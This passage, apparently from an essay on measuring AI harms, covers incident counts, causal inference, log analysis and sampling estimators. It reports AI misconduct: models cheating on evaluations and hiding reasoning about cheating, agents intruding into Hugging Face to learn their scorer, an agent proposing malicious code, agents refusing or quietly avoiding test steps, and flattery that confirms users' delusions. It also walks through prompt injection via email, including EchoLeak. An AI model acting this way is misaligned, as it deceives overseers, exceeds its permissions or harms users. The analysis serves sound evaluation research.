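Defenders of incident counts can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still make two useful claims. The first is that the number of recorded cases is a minimum for the true number. HRDAG itself says this about Syria, and Mengesha and colleagues use database totals as a lower bound for their estimates. The claim holds as long as the entries describe separate events that happened. The OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 did not establish a minimum of 77 cases, and someone had to read the entries to reach a reliable minimum of three. The AIID's figure of 10,014 people was not a minimum either, because some of them may have received good replies.

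The other claim is that changes in reporting alone are unlikely to explain a large enough change in the count. The yearly totals in the first section rose by 55% in a year. If harm did not rise, the share of harms that reach the database must have risen by 55%, which could easily happen when a subject becomes fashionable. A hundredfold rise would be much harder to explain this way, provided that the entries had first been checked for duplicates and composites. A new law that makes reporting compulsory could still cause a very large jump on its own. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting duties in the EU, California and New York as narrow, with no requirement to make the reports public, so for now such laws will add little to the public databases.

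Some harms are too common or too private to track through incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues give sexual deepfakes and conversations about self-harm as examples, and recommend surveys and company data for such harms. Surveys also produce counts, but the researcher decides whom to ask and can put the same question to a similar sample the next year.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless car crashes are the best example of incident counts that can be usefully compared over time. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. These include crashes that kill someone, put someone in hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist, as well as some that only damage property. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. But they estimate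 that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reports fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

All three factors are better controlled here than for chatbots. The regulator has defined the event, the law keeps the chance of a report fairly steady, and companies already record miles, which are a reasonable unit of exposure. A change in reporting could explain the fall only if companies had stopped reporting about four crashes in ten, at the risk of penalties.

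The mileage is the weakest part, because nobody publishes it by calendar year for the whole industry. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Waymo, the largest operator, had driven about 170 million miles in total by December 2025. They scaled this up using the average of two figures for Waymo's share of the industry, 49% of the miles and 68% of the crash reports. Using only the 49% would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 reports per million miles, and using only the 68% would give about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the conclusion holds even though the mileage estimate is rather crude.

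This conclusion is limited because most of the reports concern damaged property rather than injured people, several companies may report the same crash, and a scraped bumper counts as much as a death. The rate also doesn't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers on the same roads, which requires a comparison with human crashes under the same definition. It doesn't explain the difference between Waymo's two shares either. If the two shares cover roughly the same period, Waymo had about 2.2 times as many reports per mile as the rest of the industry combined. Its cars may drive on busier streets, it may report minor crashes more faithfully, or its cars may crash more often in the same conditions. The crash reports are the first place to look for the answer.

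## Finding out why a harm occurred

Waymo files more crash reports per mile than its competitors, and the rates alone cannot explain why. An engineer who reads the reports can see what each car did before the impact, which might explain the difference. The fifth premise is that counts do not identify causes. This is a reason to read cases only if reading them identifies causes better than counts do. That isn't obvious, because an investigator sees a harm happen once and never sees what would have happened without the AI system.

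### Evidence that separates explanations

Political scientists have the same problem with wars and revolutions, which are too rare and varied to explain with statistics. Many use a method called process tracing. The researcher reconstructs the sequence of events, lists the rival explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for traces that only one of them would have left.

Suppose a company's AI agent, which reads and answers email, sends the customer list to a stranger. An attacker may have hidden instructions in an incoming email (prompt injection). The agent may have misread an employee's request to send the list to a business partner. Or the software that connects the agent to the mail server may have filled in the wrong address.

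If there was an attack, the agent must have opened the attacker's email before it sent the list. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a hoop test, because an explanation must pass through the hoop to remain possible. Passing is only weak evidence of an attack here, since the agent opens hundreds of emails a day. Finding the stranger's address in hidden text in one email and nowhere else in the company's records would be much stronger evidence, the kind Van Evera called a smoking gun. Not finding it would not rule out an attack, because an attacker could have told the agent to assemble the address from pieces.

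Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference. For two explanations $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $e$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid e)}{P(B\mid e)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid B)}.$$

If the investigator initially thinks a misreading ($B$) is four times as likely as an attack ($A$), the odds of an attack start at 1 to 4. Finding that the agent opened the email first raises them only to 1 to 3.2, because the agent is certain to have done this after an attack but also has an 80% chance of having done it after a misreading. If the address would appear only in hidden text 90% of the time after an attack and 1% of the time after a misreading, finding it only there multiplies the odds by 90, to about 28 to 1 in favour of an attack.

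These probabilities are guesses, and the rule can't account for an explanation that nobody has listed. But one finding can settle a case if its probability differs enough between the rival explanations. A report that agents leaked 40 customer lists last year, or even 400, would barely change the odds, because it is about equally likely under all three explanations.

### Single reports in drug safety

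Drug regulators have judged individual cases for decades. A doctor reports that a patient developed a rash after starting a drug, and an assessor has to decide whether the drug caused it. In 1981, C. A. Naranjo and colleagues published ten questions for making this decision. A reaction scores 2 points if it began after the patient took the drug, 1 if it improved after the patient stopped, 2 if it returned when the patient took the drug again, and 2 if it has no other likely cause. Some answers subtract points. The drug counts as a definite cause at 9 points or more, a probable one at 5 to 8, a possible one at 1 to 4, and a doubtful one at 0 or less.

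A rash that began after the first dose, cleared up when the patient stopped taking the drug and had no other likely cause scores 5 points, which makes the drug a probable cause. If the rash also came back with a second course, the score would rise to 7, which is still only probable. Each question is about evidence that would be more likely if the drug caused the harm than if something else did, so the list is a kind of process tracing with the tests fixed in advance.

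A fixed list of questions and points made assessors more consistent. Two physicians and four pharmacists first judged 63 suspected reactions without the list, and agreement between raters ranged from 38% to 63%. With the list, it ranged from 83% to 92%. Consistent assessors can still all be wrong, and the points are themselves a judgment about how much each answer matters.

Some of the questions carry over to AI. If a woman stops sleeping after weeks of late conversations with a companion chatbot, and sleeps again once she deletes it, the timing is consistent with the chatbot having caused the problem, though she may have deleted it because she was already getting better. Other questions are harder to apply. Every patient gets the same tablet, but a chatbot says different things to each user, and its developer may replace the model partway through, so earlier reports may concern what is effectively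 a different product. Nobody could ethically send a suicidal teenager back to a chatbot to see whether the crisis returned. Even with drugs, regulators usually treat a single report as a reason to look for better evidence.

### What an investigator of AI agents needs

The most detailed procedure of this kind for AI agents is in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes that can run from an airline's organisation to a pilot's error. The paper sorts possible causes into three groups: system factors, which developers build into the agent; contextual factors, which the agent meets in use; and cognitive errors, which are faults in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does. The term "cognitive" refers to observable faults in behaviour and does not imply that agents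 think as people do.

These categories generate hypotheses, and each hypothesis tells the investigator which records to ask for. Applied to the leaked customer list, assuming there was an attack, they might look like this:

| Kind of cause | In the leak | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The software did not filter hidden instructions out of incoming email | Logs of the connecting software, technical documentation, records of recent changes |
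| Contextual factor | The agent could read an inbox that strangers can write to | The emails and requests the agent received |
| Cognitive error | The agent treated the attacker's text as a request from its user | The agent's written reasoning and its actions |

All three rows can be true of the same leak, and each suggests a repair, so it would be a mistake to look for a single real cause.

Ezell and colleagues try the procedure on EchoLeak, a security hole in Microsoft 365 Copilot that resembled the invented leak. Researchers found that a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the hole after they reported it. A count would record EchoLeak as one vulnerability. From the public record, Ezell and colleagues could also establish that Copilot's software had stopped neither the hidden instructions nor the outgoing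 data, but not whether the model had failed to tell the hidden text from a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the documentation of its defences before and after the repair.

Even with complete records, a developer sometimes cannot determine why a harm occurred. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had all the documents, yet it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the flattery.

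Investigators also need to treat the model's written reasoning with care because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it does not always reflect the process that produced the answer. They also cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the behaviour. An incriminating sentence in the reasoning is good evidence, but an investigator learns much less from the absence of one.

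### One cause for each of 1,331 incidents

Public databases contain almost none of these records, but researchers still use the databases to study how harms arise. Jiao and colleagues, whose account of the school gun alert appeared earlier, collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or credibly could have. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them. After a pilot on part of the collection, two team members independently coded the remaining incidents. For each one, they recorded the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and one primary failure mode, meaning the failure closest to the harm. They settled disagreements by discussion.

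On a random 150 incidents, compared before those discussions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. Both values allow only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's own standard, and Jiao and colleagues call everything that depends on the failure modes provisional. The failures fell into four families:

| Family | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and governance | 779 | 59% |
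| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour and technical faults | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children is associated mostly with deployment, governance and misuse rather than with defects in models. The low alpha may weaken this conclusion less than it seems to. The coders had most trouble distinguishing violations of a setting's norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. The categories in each pair belong to the same family, so confusing them would not change the table.

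The sources are a bigger worry. A journalist can discover that an app accepted 13-year-olds without checking their age, but rarely that a fault in the training data made a model respond badly. Coders can choose only among the failures that the reports describe. Deployment failures may therefore rank first in the table partly because outsiders can see them.

Allowing only one failure per incident also forces odd choices. Jiao and colleagues coded the gun alert as a fault in the system's reliability, although they traced its severity to the procedure that followed. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded every failure mode that applied in 499 incidents, and they also found that most involved problems of use. This gives some reassurance about the one-failure rule, but not about the sources, because both studies relied on public reports.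 Where a report didn't show whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case, so their coding of those incidents can't establish why a harm occurred. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been wrong.

Jiao and colleagues describe a "pathway" from a failure to a harm when both codes appear on the same incident. They mean only an association, and they test no hypotheses. In several of the pairings they highlight, the failure and the harm are barely associated. If failures and harms were unrelated, the expected number of incidents with both codes would be the failure's total times the harm's total, divided by 1,331.

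| Failure and harm | Incidents with both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of contextual norms; harm to dignity or identity | 147 | 142 |
| Violation of contextual norms; psychological harm | 117 | 122 |
| Over-reliance or misleadingly human design; psychological harm | 49 | 45 |
| Malicious use; sexualisation or sexual exploitation | 100 | 77 |

Only the last pairing stands out. Norm violations and psychological harm often appear together mainly because both are common in the collection. Finding out whether the failings caused the harm would require data on deployments that had the same failings but harmed nobody, and the collection contains none.

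This study supports the fifth premise, but awkwardly for its defenders, because the results do not identify causes even though people read all 1,331 cases. They read each case to fill in a few fields, and the reports mostly lacked the evidence needed to tell one explanation from another.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

Researchers who test AI agents have full logs, but far too many to read. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how to combine reading with automated search. The analyst begins with a question, such as why an agent did badly, and reads a sample of transcripts. A random sample shows what is typical, but they also advise seeking out transcripts likely to be informative, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps or tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results. Rare but important subjects,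 such as mental health crises, need a larger share of the sample than they have in the data.

The analyst turns what they notice into a rubric, a written rule for classifying transcripts, which a language model can then apply to the whole collection. The last step before computing any statistics is to check the model's labels against human labels. Dubois and colleagues stress that this check must include transcripts the model did not flag, because any cases it missed are among them.

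In the researchers' own example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a test of hacking skills. The researchers read the outputs and found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "not able", but many refusals used other words. They then wrote a rubric with four classes. They found one of these, for agents that avoid a task without ever saying no, by reading the outputs, because nobody would have known to search for it.

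The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did an early review of this sort, covering 6,390 transcripts of agents based on nine models attempting 71 hacking challenges. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same review found a model that refused roughly 30% of tasks through the submission tool, the channel for handing in an answer. AISI's summary doesn't mention the submission tool, so the two accounts may concern different findings. Either way, a pass rate would record a refusal as a failure, even though the agent might have been able to do the task.

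Cheating creates the reverse problem, since a success may not reflect ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts runs with cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, and that counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. R&D World adds that excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

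All three calculations used the same runs, but their estimates varied by a factor of about 24 because they differed in how they treated successes that came from cheating. Identifying those successes required examining how the model had achieved them.

AISI's review and METR's estimate concern capability scores, not harm, but a good safety score can likewise come from a model's lack of ability or a broken tool.

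METR's August 2026 investigation concerned a real intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The count showed that about 700 agents took part, and reading individual cases suggested that their main motive was to find out how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

In AISI's own incident, the one with 122 runs mentioned earlier, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project during a test. AISI reviewed every run, using automated scanning and expert reading, to establish what had happened and whether anything similar had happened elsewhere. Explaining the incident took a further inquiry, published on 23 October 2026, into why the model, Mythos 5, had pursued an attack that nobody had sanctioned.

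### Is reading logs worth the trouble?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible tests of agents require log analysis. One of the three objections they answer is that testers should build better tests, so that nobody needs to read logs. They reply that testers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Their main evidence is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: nine contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

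The doubling is weak evidence that the removed tasks were faulty. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents almost never solved, and removing such tasks raises an average whether they are faulty or just hard. Their case rests on their manual check of each task. If the answer key requires an action that the policy forbids, the task is faulty, whatever happens to the average. Other researchers had independently found many of the same faults.

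Another opposing view is that outcomes are what matter, so an agent that succeeds by a trick has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict what an agent will do in the real world, where the trick may not work. They found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the corrected airline test, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini. This reply works for prediction but is weaker once harm has occurred, because an injured person is injured however the agent went about it. The reason to read the log is then to prevent further harm and assign blame.

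The third view is that log analysis at scale is expensive and, because it relies on language models as judges, repeats the problems it was meant to solve. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is more informative than doing extra runs.

Mohl and colleagues offer a test of that reply. They had language models look for four kinds of fault in transcripts and compared the results with human verdicts. GPT-5.4 found 93% of the transcripts in which the agent could have passed by guessing. It found 74% of the failures caused by broken tools, but only about one in six of its flags for this fault was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found just 17% of these failures. Mohl and colleagues suggest that commands routinely fail in such runs, and that judging whether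 a failure matters requires knowing what the test's designers intended. In one test, for example, the designers had deliberately left software packages uninstalled. The models therefore did worst on the task that most resembles identifying a cause. The human reviewers had seen the models' verdicts before giving their own, which may have inflated the agreement between them.

### Hindsight, vivid cases and closed files

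People who read a case usually know how it ended, and that affects what they see in it. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one. Someone who knows that a chatbot's user died will probably see warnings in the conversation that would have looked like ordinary gloom before the death.

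Analysts can reduce this bias by hiding the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues similarly withheld the test's verdict from the language models that judged whether an agent deserved to pass. Hiding the outcome is harder when it is a widely reported death.

Choosing cases because they are vivid can also mislead analysts about causes. If a chatbot declared its affection in 40 of 50 conversations that ended badly, an analyst who read only those might blame the declarations, even if they also appeared in 40 of 50 harmless conversations from the same service. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise analysts to compare how often a behaviour occurs with each outcome before making claims about its effect. A single confirmed case is still enough to show that something can happen, and one in which an agent deleted a company's database is worth acting on.

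It gives no frequency, however. Analysts can get a limit on the frequency by reading transcripts at random. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of transcripts and a reader notices it 80% of the time, the chance of reading $n$ transcripts and finding nothing is

$$(1-0.05\times0.8)^n,$$

which falls below 5% at about 75 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues use this figure, and about 120 for an automated judge that catches only half the instances. Someone who reads 75 and finds nothing can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%, but not that it is below one in a thousand, and many serious harms are rarer than that.

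Often nobody can read the case because the conversation was deleted or never stored. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. If a harm builds up over six months without setting off a detector, the early conversations may be deleted before anyone asks for them. Keeping all conversations for longer would help investigators, but it would also expose the private conversations of millions of people who were not harmed.

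Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller logs on request. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend anonymised transcripts with restricted access. This protects users, but the public must then rely on a few readers whose conclusions others cannot check. Those readers may also depend on the AI company. For example, METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

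### Causes that only a comparison can show

Some causes leave no trace in any single case. Suppose a million teenagers use a companion chatbot, and 1,200 of them go to hospital after harming themselves in a year, when 1,000 would have done so without it. The chatbot raised the rate by 20%. If the ratio of the two rates is $R$, the excess is

$$\frac{R-1}{R}=\frac{0.2}{1.2}\approx 17\%$$

of the cases, or 200 of the 1,200. An investigator with all 1,200 files could not pick out those 200. Many of the files would contain alarming conversations, because distressed teenagers talk about their distress, and most of those teenagers would have ended up in hospital anyway.

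A comparison group reveals the excess only if it is otherwise similar to the group being studied. Teenagers who seek out a companion chatbot may have been lonelier to begin with, so comparing them with teenagers who don't use one could make the chatbot seem responsible for loneliness they already had. Random assignment solves this problem. A company could give a new safeguard first to a randomly chosen half of its users and count the crises in each half. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between the counts must be due to the safeguard.

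The fifth premise is therefore too strong if it covers every count. A single total can't identify a cause, but comparing totals from randomly assigned groups can identify an average effect, and does so better than any number of case studies. Kirgis and colleagues accept this for their own method and advise against making causal claims from logs without an experiment or something close to one.

An average effect doesn't show how many people were harmed and how many were helped. The 200 extra hospital visits could mean that the chatbot harmed 200 teenagers, or that it harmed 500 and helped 300. An experiment also doesn't explain how its effect came about. In the biology trial described earlier, only a later reading of conversations and notebooks showed how often people had started lab work with the wrong DNA fragments.

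With software, an investigator can sometimes run an experiment on a single case. In the case of the leaked customer list, she can restore the inbox as it was, run the agent 100 times, and then run it another 100 times without the suspicious email. If the agent sends the list 60 times with the email and never without it, the email caused the leak, at least in that set-up. She would have used process tracing to choose which email to remove, and a count to confirm its effect. Ezell and colleagues point out that such a reconstruction needs the same version of the model in the same environment, which outsiders can rarely obtain. An investigator also can't rerun the human side of a case, such as the months a teenager spent talking to a chatbot.

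## Counting and reading the same sample

A company that handles a million conversations cannot have people read them all, and reading only the alarming ones would not show how common they are. Two-phase sampling gets around both problems. First, a judge that is cheap to run, such as a language model, labels every conversation. Then people read a random sample of the conversations it flagged and a random sample of the rest. The flagged sample shows how many flags are false alarms, and the unflagged sample shows how much the judge missed. Chouldechova and colleagues contrast the judge used in a test with an imaginary "oracle" that always applies the definition of harm correctly, and careful readers are the nearest available substitute for that oracle.

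### A million conversations, twice

Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge flags 20,000 of 1 million conversations. Readers review 400 of the flagged conversations and classify 100 as harmful under a written rule. If a quarter of all flagged conversations are harmful, there are 5,000 harmful conversations among them. The readers also review 2,000 of the 980,000 unflagged conversations and find 2 harmful ones, which suggests another 980. The estimated total is 5,980.

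In the next period the judge flags only 15,000 of 1 million conversations, but readers class 160 of 400 as harmful.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmful, of the flagged ones read | 100 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
| Harmful, of the unflagged ones read | 2 of 2,000 | 2 of 2,000 |
| Estimated harmful and flagged | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Estimated harmful but unflagged | 980 | 985 |
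| Estimated total | 5,980 | 6,985 |
| 95% interval | 4,380 to 7,580 | 5,440 to 8,530 |

Flags fell by a quarter while the estimate rose by 17%. A company that published only the flags would report an improvement.

The intervals come from adding the uncertainty of the two samples. If $N$ is the number of conversations in a group, $n$ the number read and $p$ the share found harmful, with subscripts for flagged and unflagged, the margin of error is

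$$1.96\sqrt{N_f^2\,\frac{p_f(1-p_f)}{n_f}+N_u^2\,\frac{p_u(1-p_u)}{n_u}}.$$

The margin of error is about 1,600 for the first period's estimate and 1,540 for the second's. The estimate rose by 1,005 between the periods, with a margin of about 2,220, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1,200 to a rise of about 3,200.

The upper limits of even these intervals are too low, because the formula is unreliable when a sample contains only two harmful conversations. An exact method puts the number of harmful unflagged conversations in the first period between about 120 and 3,500, which would widen the interval for the total to roughly 4,800 to 8,700. Each harmful conversation in the unflagged sample represents 490 others, so reversing one doubtful verdict would change the estimated total by about 490. If readers had found three harmful conversations in the first period's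 sample and one in the second's, the totals would have been about 6,470 and 6,490, and the apparent rise would have almost disappeared.

The readings do show that flagged conversations became more likely to be harmful. The harmful share rose by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. False alarms fell from about 15,000 to 9,000, which more than accounts for the drop of 5,000 in flags. Reading the false alarms might also show why they fell. For example, most of those in the first period may have been scenes from users' novels, and the company may then have adjusted the judge to recognise fiction.

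If the true rise is about 1,000, confirming it would take nearly five times as much reading, or about 12,000 conversations per period. At five minutes each, that is around 1,000 hours per period, and many conversations take far longer to read.

### Correcting the judge

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease, and worked out the necessary adjustment. It is the judge-error formula used earlier for comparing chatbots, solved for the true rate:

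$$a=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

In the first period, the readings imply that the judge catches about 84% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 1.51% of the others. With a reported rate $r$ of 2%, the formula gives the same 5,980 harmful conversations per million.

Reusing the judge's error rates from the first period would avoid the work of reading conversations in the second, but it gives an impossible estimate here. In the second period $r$ is 1.5%, slightly below the assumed false positive rate, so the formula gives about −110 harmful conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing error rates for another AI model assumes "judge-invariance", meaning that the judge makes the same mistakes about both models. Reusing them for another period requires the same assumption, which does not hold here. The paper also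 warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when a judge flags harmful conversations hardly more often than harmless ones.

Impossible results also occur in real data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model judge checked whether items recommended by other models existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three hand-labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, but a reader could easily mistake the zero for evidence that nothing happened.

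The correction cannot help if the judge flags nothing, because zero multiplied by any correction is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a judge of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing although the batch contained faults. People who read unflagged transcripts could find those faults, so the second sample is worth having even though nearly everything in it is harmless.

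### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't estimate the judge's two error rates separately. Analysts take the judge's rate $r$ and subtract the average amount by which the judge overcounted in a random hand-read sample of $m$ conversations:

$$\hat a=r-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(J_j-H_j).$$

$J_j$ is 1 if the judge flagged conversation $j$, $H_j$ is 1 if readers found it harmful, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose readers check 2,400 conversations from the first period, chosen at random whether or not they were flagged, and find 36 false alarms and 2 harmful conversations that the judge missed. The judge overcounted by 34 in 2,400, or about 14,170 per million. Subtracting that from the 20,000 flags leaves an estimate of about 5,830 harmful conversations.

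*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method's estimates vary less in large samples than those of the older correction. The paper also studies a tuned version, which gives the judge's labels whatever weight makes the estimate most precise. With yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is as precise in large samples as the best method the paper derives. That best method is based on replacing each label with the share of conversations with that label that readers found harmful, and then taking the average. In the first period, each flag becomes 0.25 and each missing flag becomes 0.001, and the average is again 5,980 per million.

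The table applies their variance formulas to the example and shows how much the design matters. Each row uses 2,400 readings from the first period.

| Conversations read | Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 at random | Ignore the judge | 3,100 |
| 2,400 at random | Rogan and Gladen's correction | 6,100 |
| 2,400 at random | Prediction-powered inference, plain | 5,000 |
| 2,400 at random | Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2,750 |
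| 400 flagged and 2,000 unflagged | Two-phase estimate | 1,600 |

Two of the methods do worse than ignoring the judge, because three in four of its flags are false alarms and correcting for them adds noise. Most of the improvement comes from heavily oversampling flagged conversations, which make up 2% of traffic. This also gives people more harmful conversations to study, with 102 in the two-phase sample compared to about 14 in a random sample of the same size.

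The analyst must then weight the two groups by their real sizes. Simply dividing 102 by 2,400 would give a harmful share of 4.25% of conversations, about seven times the weighted estimate.

All these methods assume the readers are correct, although earlier sections showed that trained people often disagree. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding both the judge's verdict and the researcher's expected result from readers. The labelling form in the catalogue study displayed the judge's verdict, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it. A company comparing two periods should also mix the transcripts from both and hide the dates. Otherwise, readers who become stricter over the year will make harm appear to rise.

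### Severe harms that almost never happen

Suppose 50 of the million conversations contain detailed encouragement to suicide. A random sample of 2,000 would have about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. If readers found none in $n$ conversations, the rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. With $n$ = 2,000, there could be up to about 1,470 severe cases among the 980,000 unflagged conversations.

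Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a broader search when a behaviour is rare, then having people review what it finds. A company could have its judge mark every conversation with clear signs of a crisis, and have people read them all. If they find 30 severe cases in 1,000 marked conversations, that count has no sampling error because they read every one. Another 20,000 conversations might have fainter signs. If people read 2,000 of these, each severe case they find counts as 10, so finding one brings the estimated total to 40. If readers also assign each case a severity level, the same weighting gives an estimate for every level, without anyone having to decide how many mild cases equal a severe one.

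Extra sampling helps only where the judge has some reason for suspicion. To rule out more than about 50 severe cases among the other 979,000 conversations, people would have to read nearly 59,000 of them without finding one. A company that reports 40 severe cases should therefore also report how many it could have missed in the group it hardly read.

### Choosing cases after seeing the numbers

Political scientists also combine statistics with case studies, but they often choose their cases for a different purpose. *Nested Analysis as a Mixed-Method Strategy for Comparative Research* (Lieberman, 2005) sets out a design in which statistical analysis helps researchers choose cases to study closely and can also further test hypotheses. A researcher might find that rich countries generally collect more tax, then study a poor country that collects a lot.

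An AI developer could do something similar by predicting the chance of harm from a conversation's topic, length and language, and then reading the harmful conversations that had looked safest. After reading thirty of these, the developer might discover that the judge misses threats written in Swahili. It could not use them to estimate what share of all conversations are harmful, because it chose them for being exceptions. A random sample would allow that estimate, but reading one is a slow way to find an explanation because most of the cases are ordinary.

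Rohlfing (2008), in *What You See and What You Get*, warns that nested analysis sometimes gains nothing over a single method and can even do worse. For example, if a statistical model leaves out an important cause, an ordinary case may look exceptional, and the researcher may study the wrong one. Rohlfing also observes that most studies he knows that combine statistics and case studies begin with the statistics, probably because many researchers think case studies are worthwhile only when the statistics show a pattern. If AI developers followed that rule, they would never read cases of a harm that their judge cannot detect.

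A developer can use both kinds of reading but should keep them apart. It has to fix the random sample before anyone sees the results, and it should leave cases chosen later out of the estimate. Selective checking also biases the estimate. Suppose the company in the example dislikes its second estimate and asks senior staff to recheck only the 160 flagged conversations that readers classed as harmful. If they overturn 16 verdicts, the estimate falls by 600. They might have reversed just as many in the other direction if they had also rechecked the 240 that readers passed.

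### A study of real conversations

The disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues applies part of this design to real use. It took a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai's consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability.

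Severe potential to distort beliefs was more common than the other two severe kinds, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually adopted a false belief (0.048%) or taken an action that was not truly their own (0.018%).

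To check the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, but a difference of one level can still decide whether a conversation counts as severe. Fifty conversations are also too few to show whether the false positive rate is as low as these estimates need. If the model had wrongly rated only one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of the 1,140, about two-thirds, would be false alarms.

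The researchers checked the small model on 5,000 conversations for which users had sent feedback. It excluded 12% of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it excluded the same share in ordinary traffic, the published rates for those levels would be about 12% too low. But this check used the larger model's ratings as the standard, so it could not reveal anything that both models missed.

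The published intervals account for sampling error but not for the models' mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes both in its intervals. Its authors recalculated their corrected rate 10,000 times, each time resampling the data and drawing new error rates for the judge from the range consistent with their 164 hand-labelled examples.

The study's machine-written summaries of similar conversations contain much that the rates leave out. They suggest that Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with what users already thought, and seldom by making things up. In some summaries, users claimed to be prophets or targets of surveillance, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". A developer who only improved the model's factual accuracy might therefore miss most of the problem. Conversations that could distort beliefs usually escalated, while those in which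 users handed over decisions mostly stayed at the same level.

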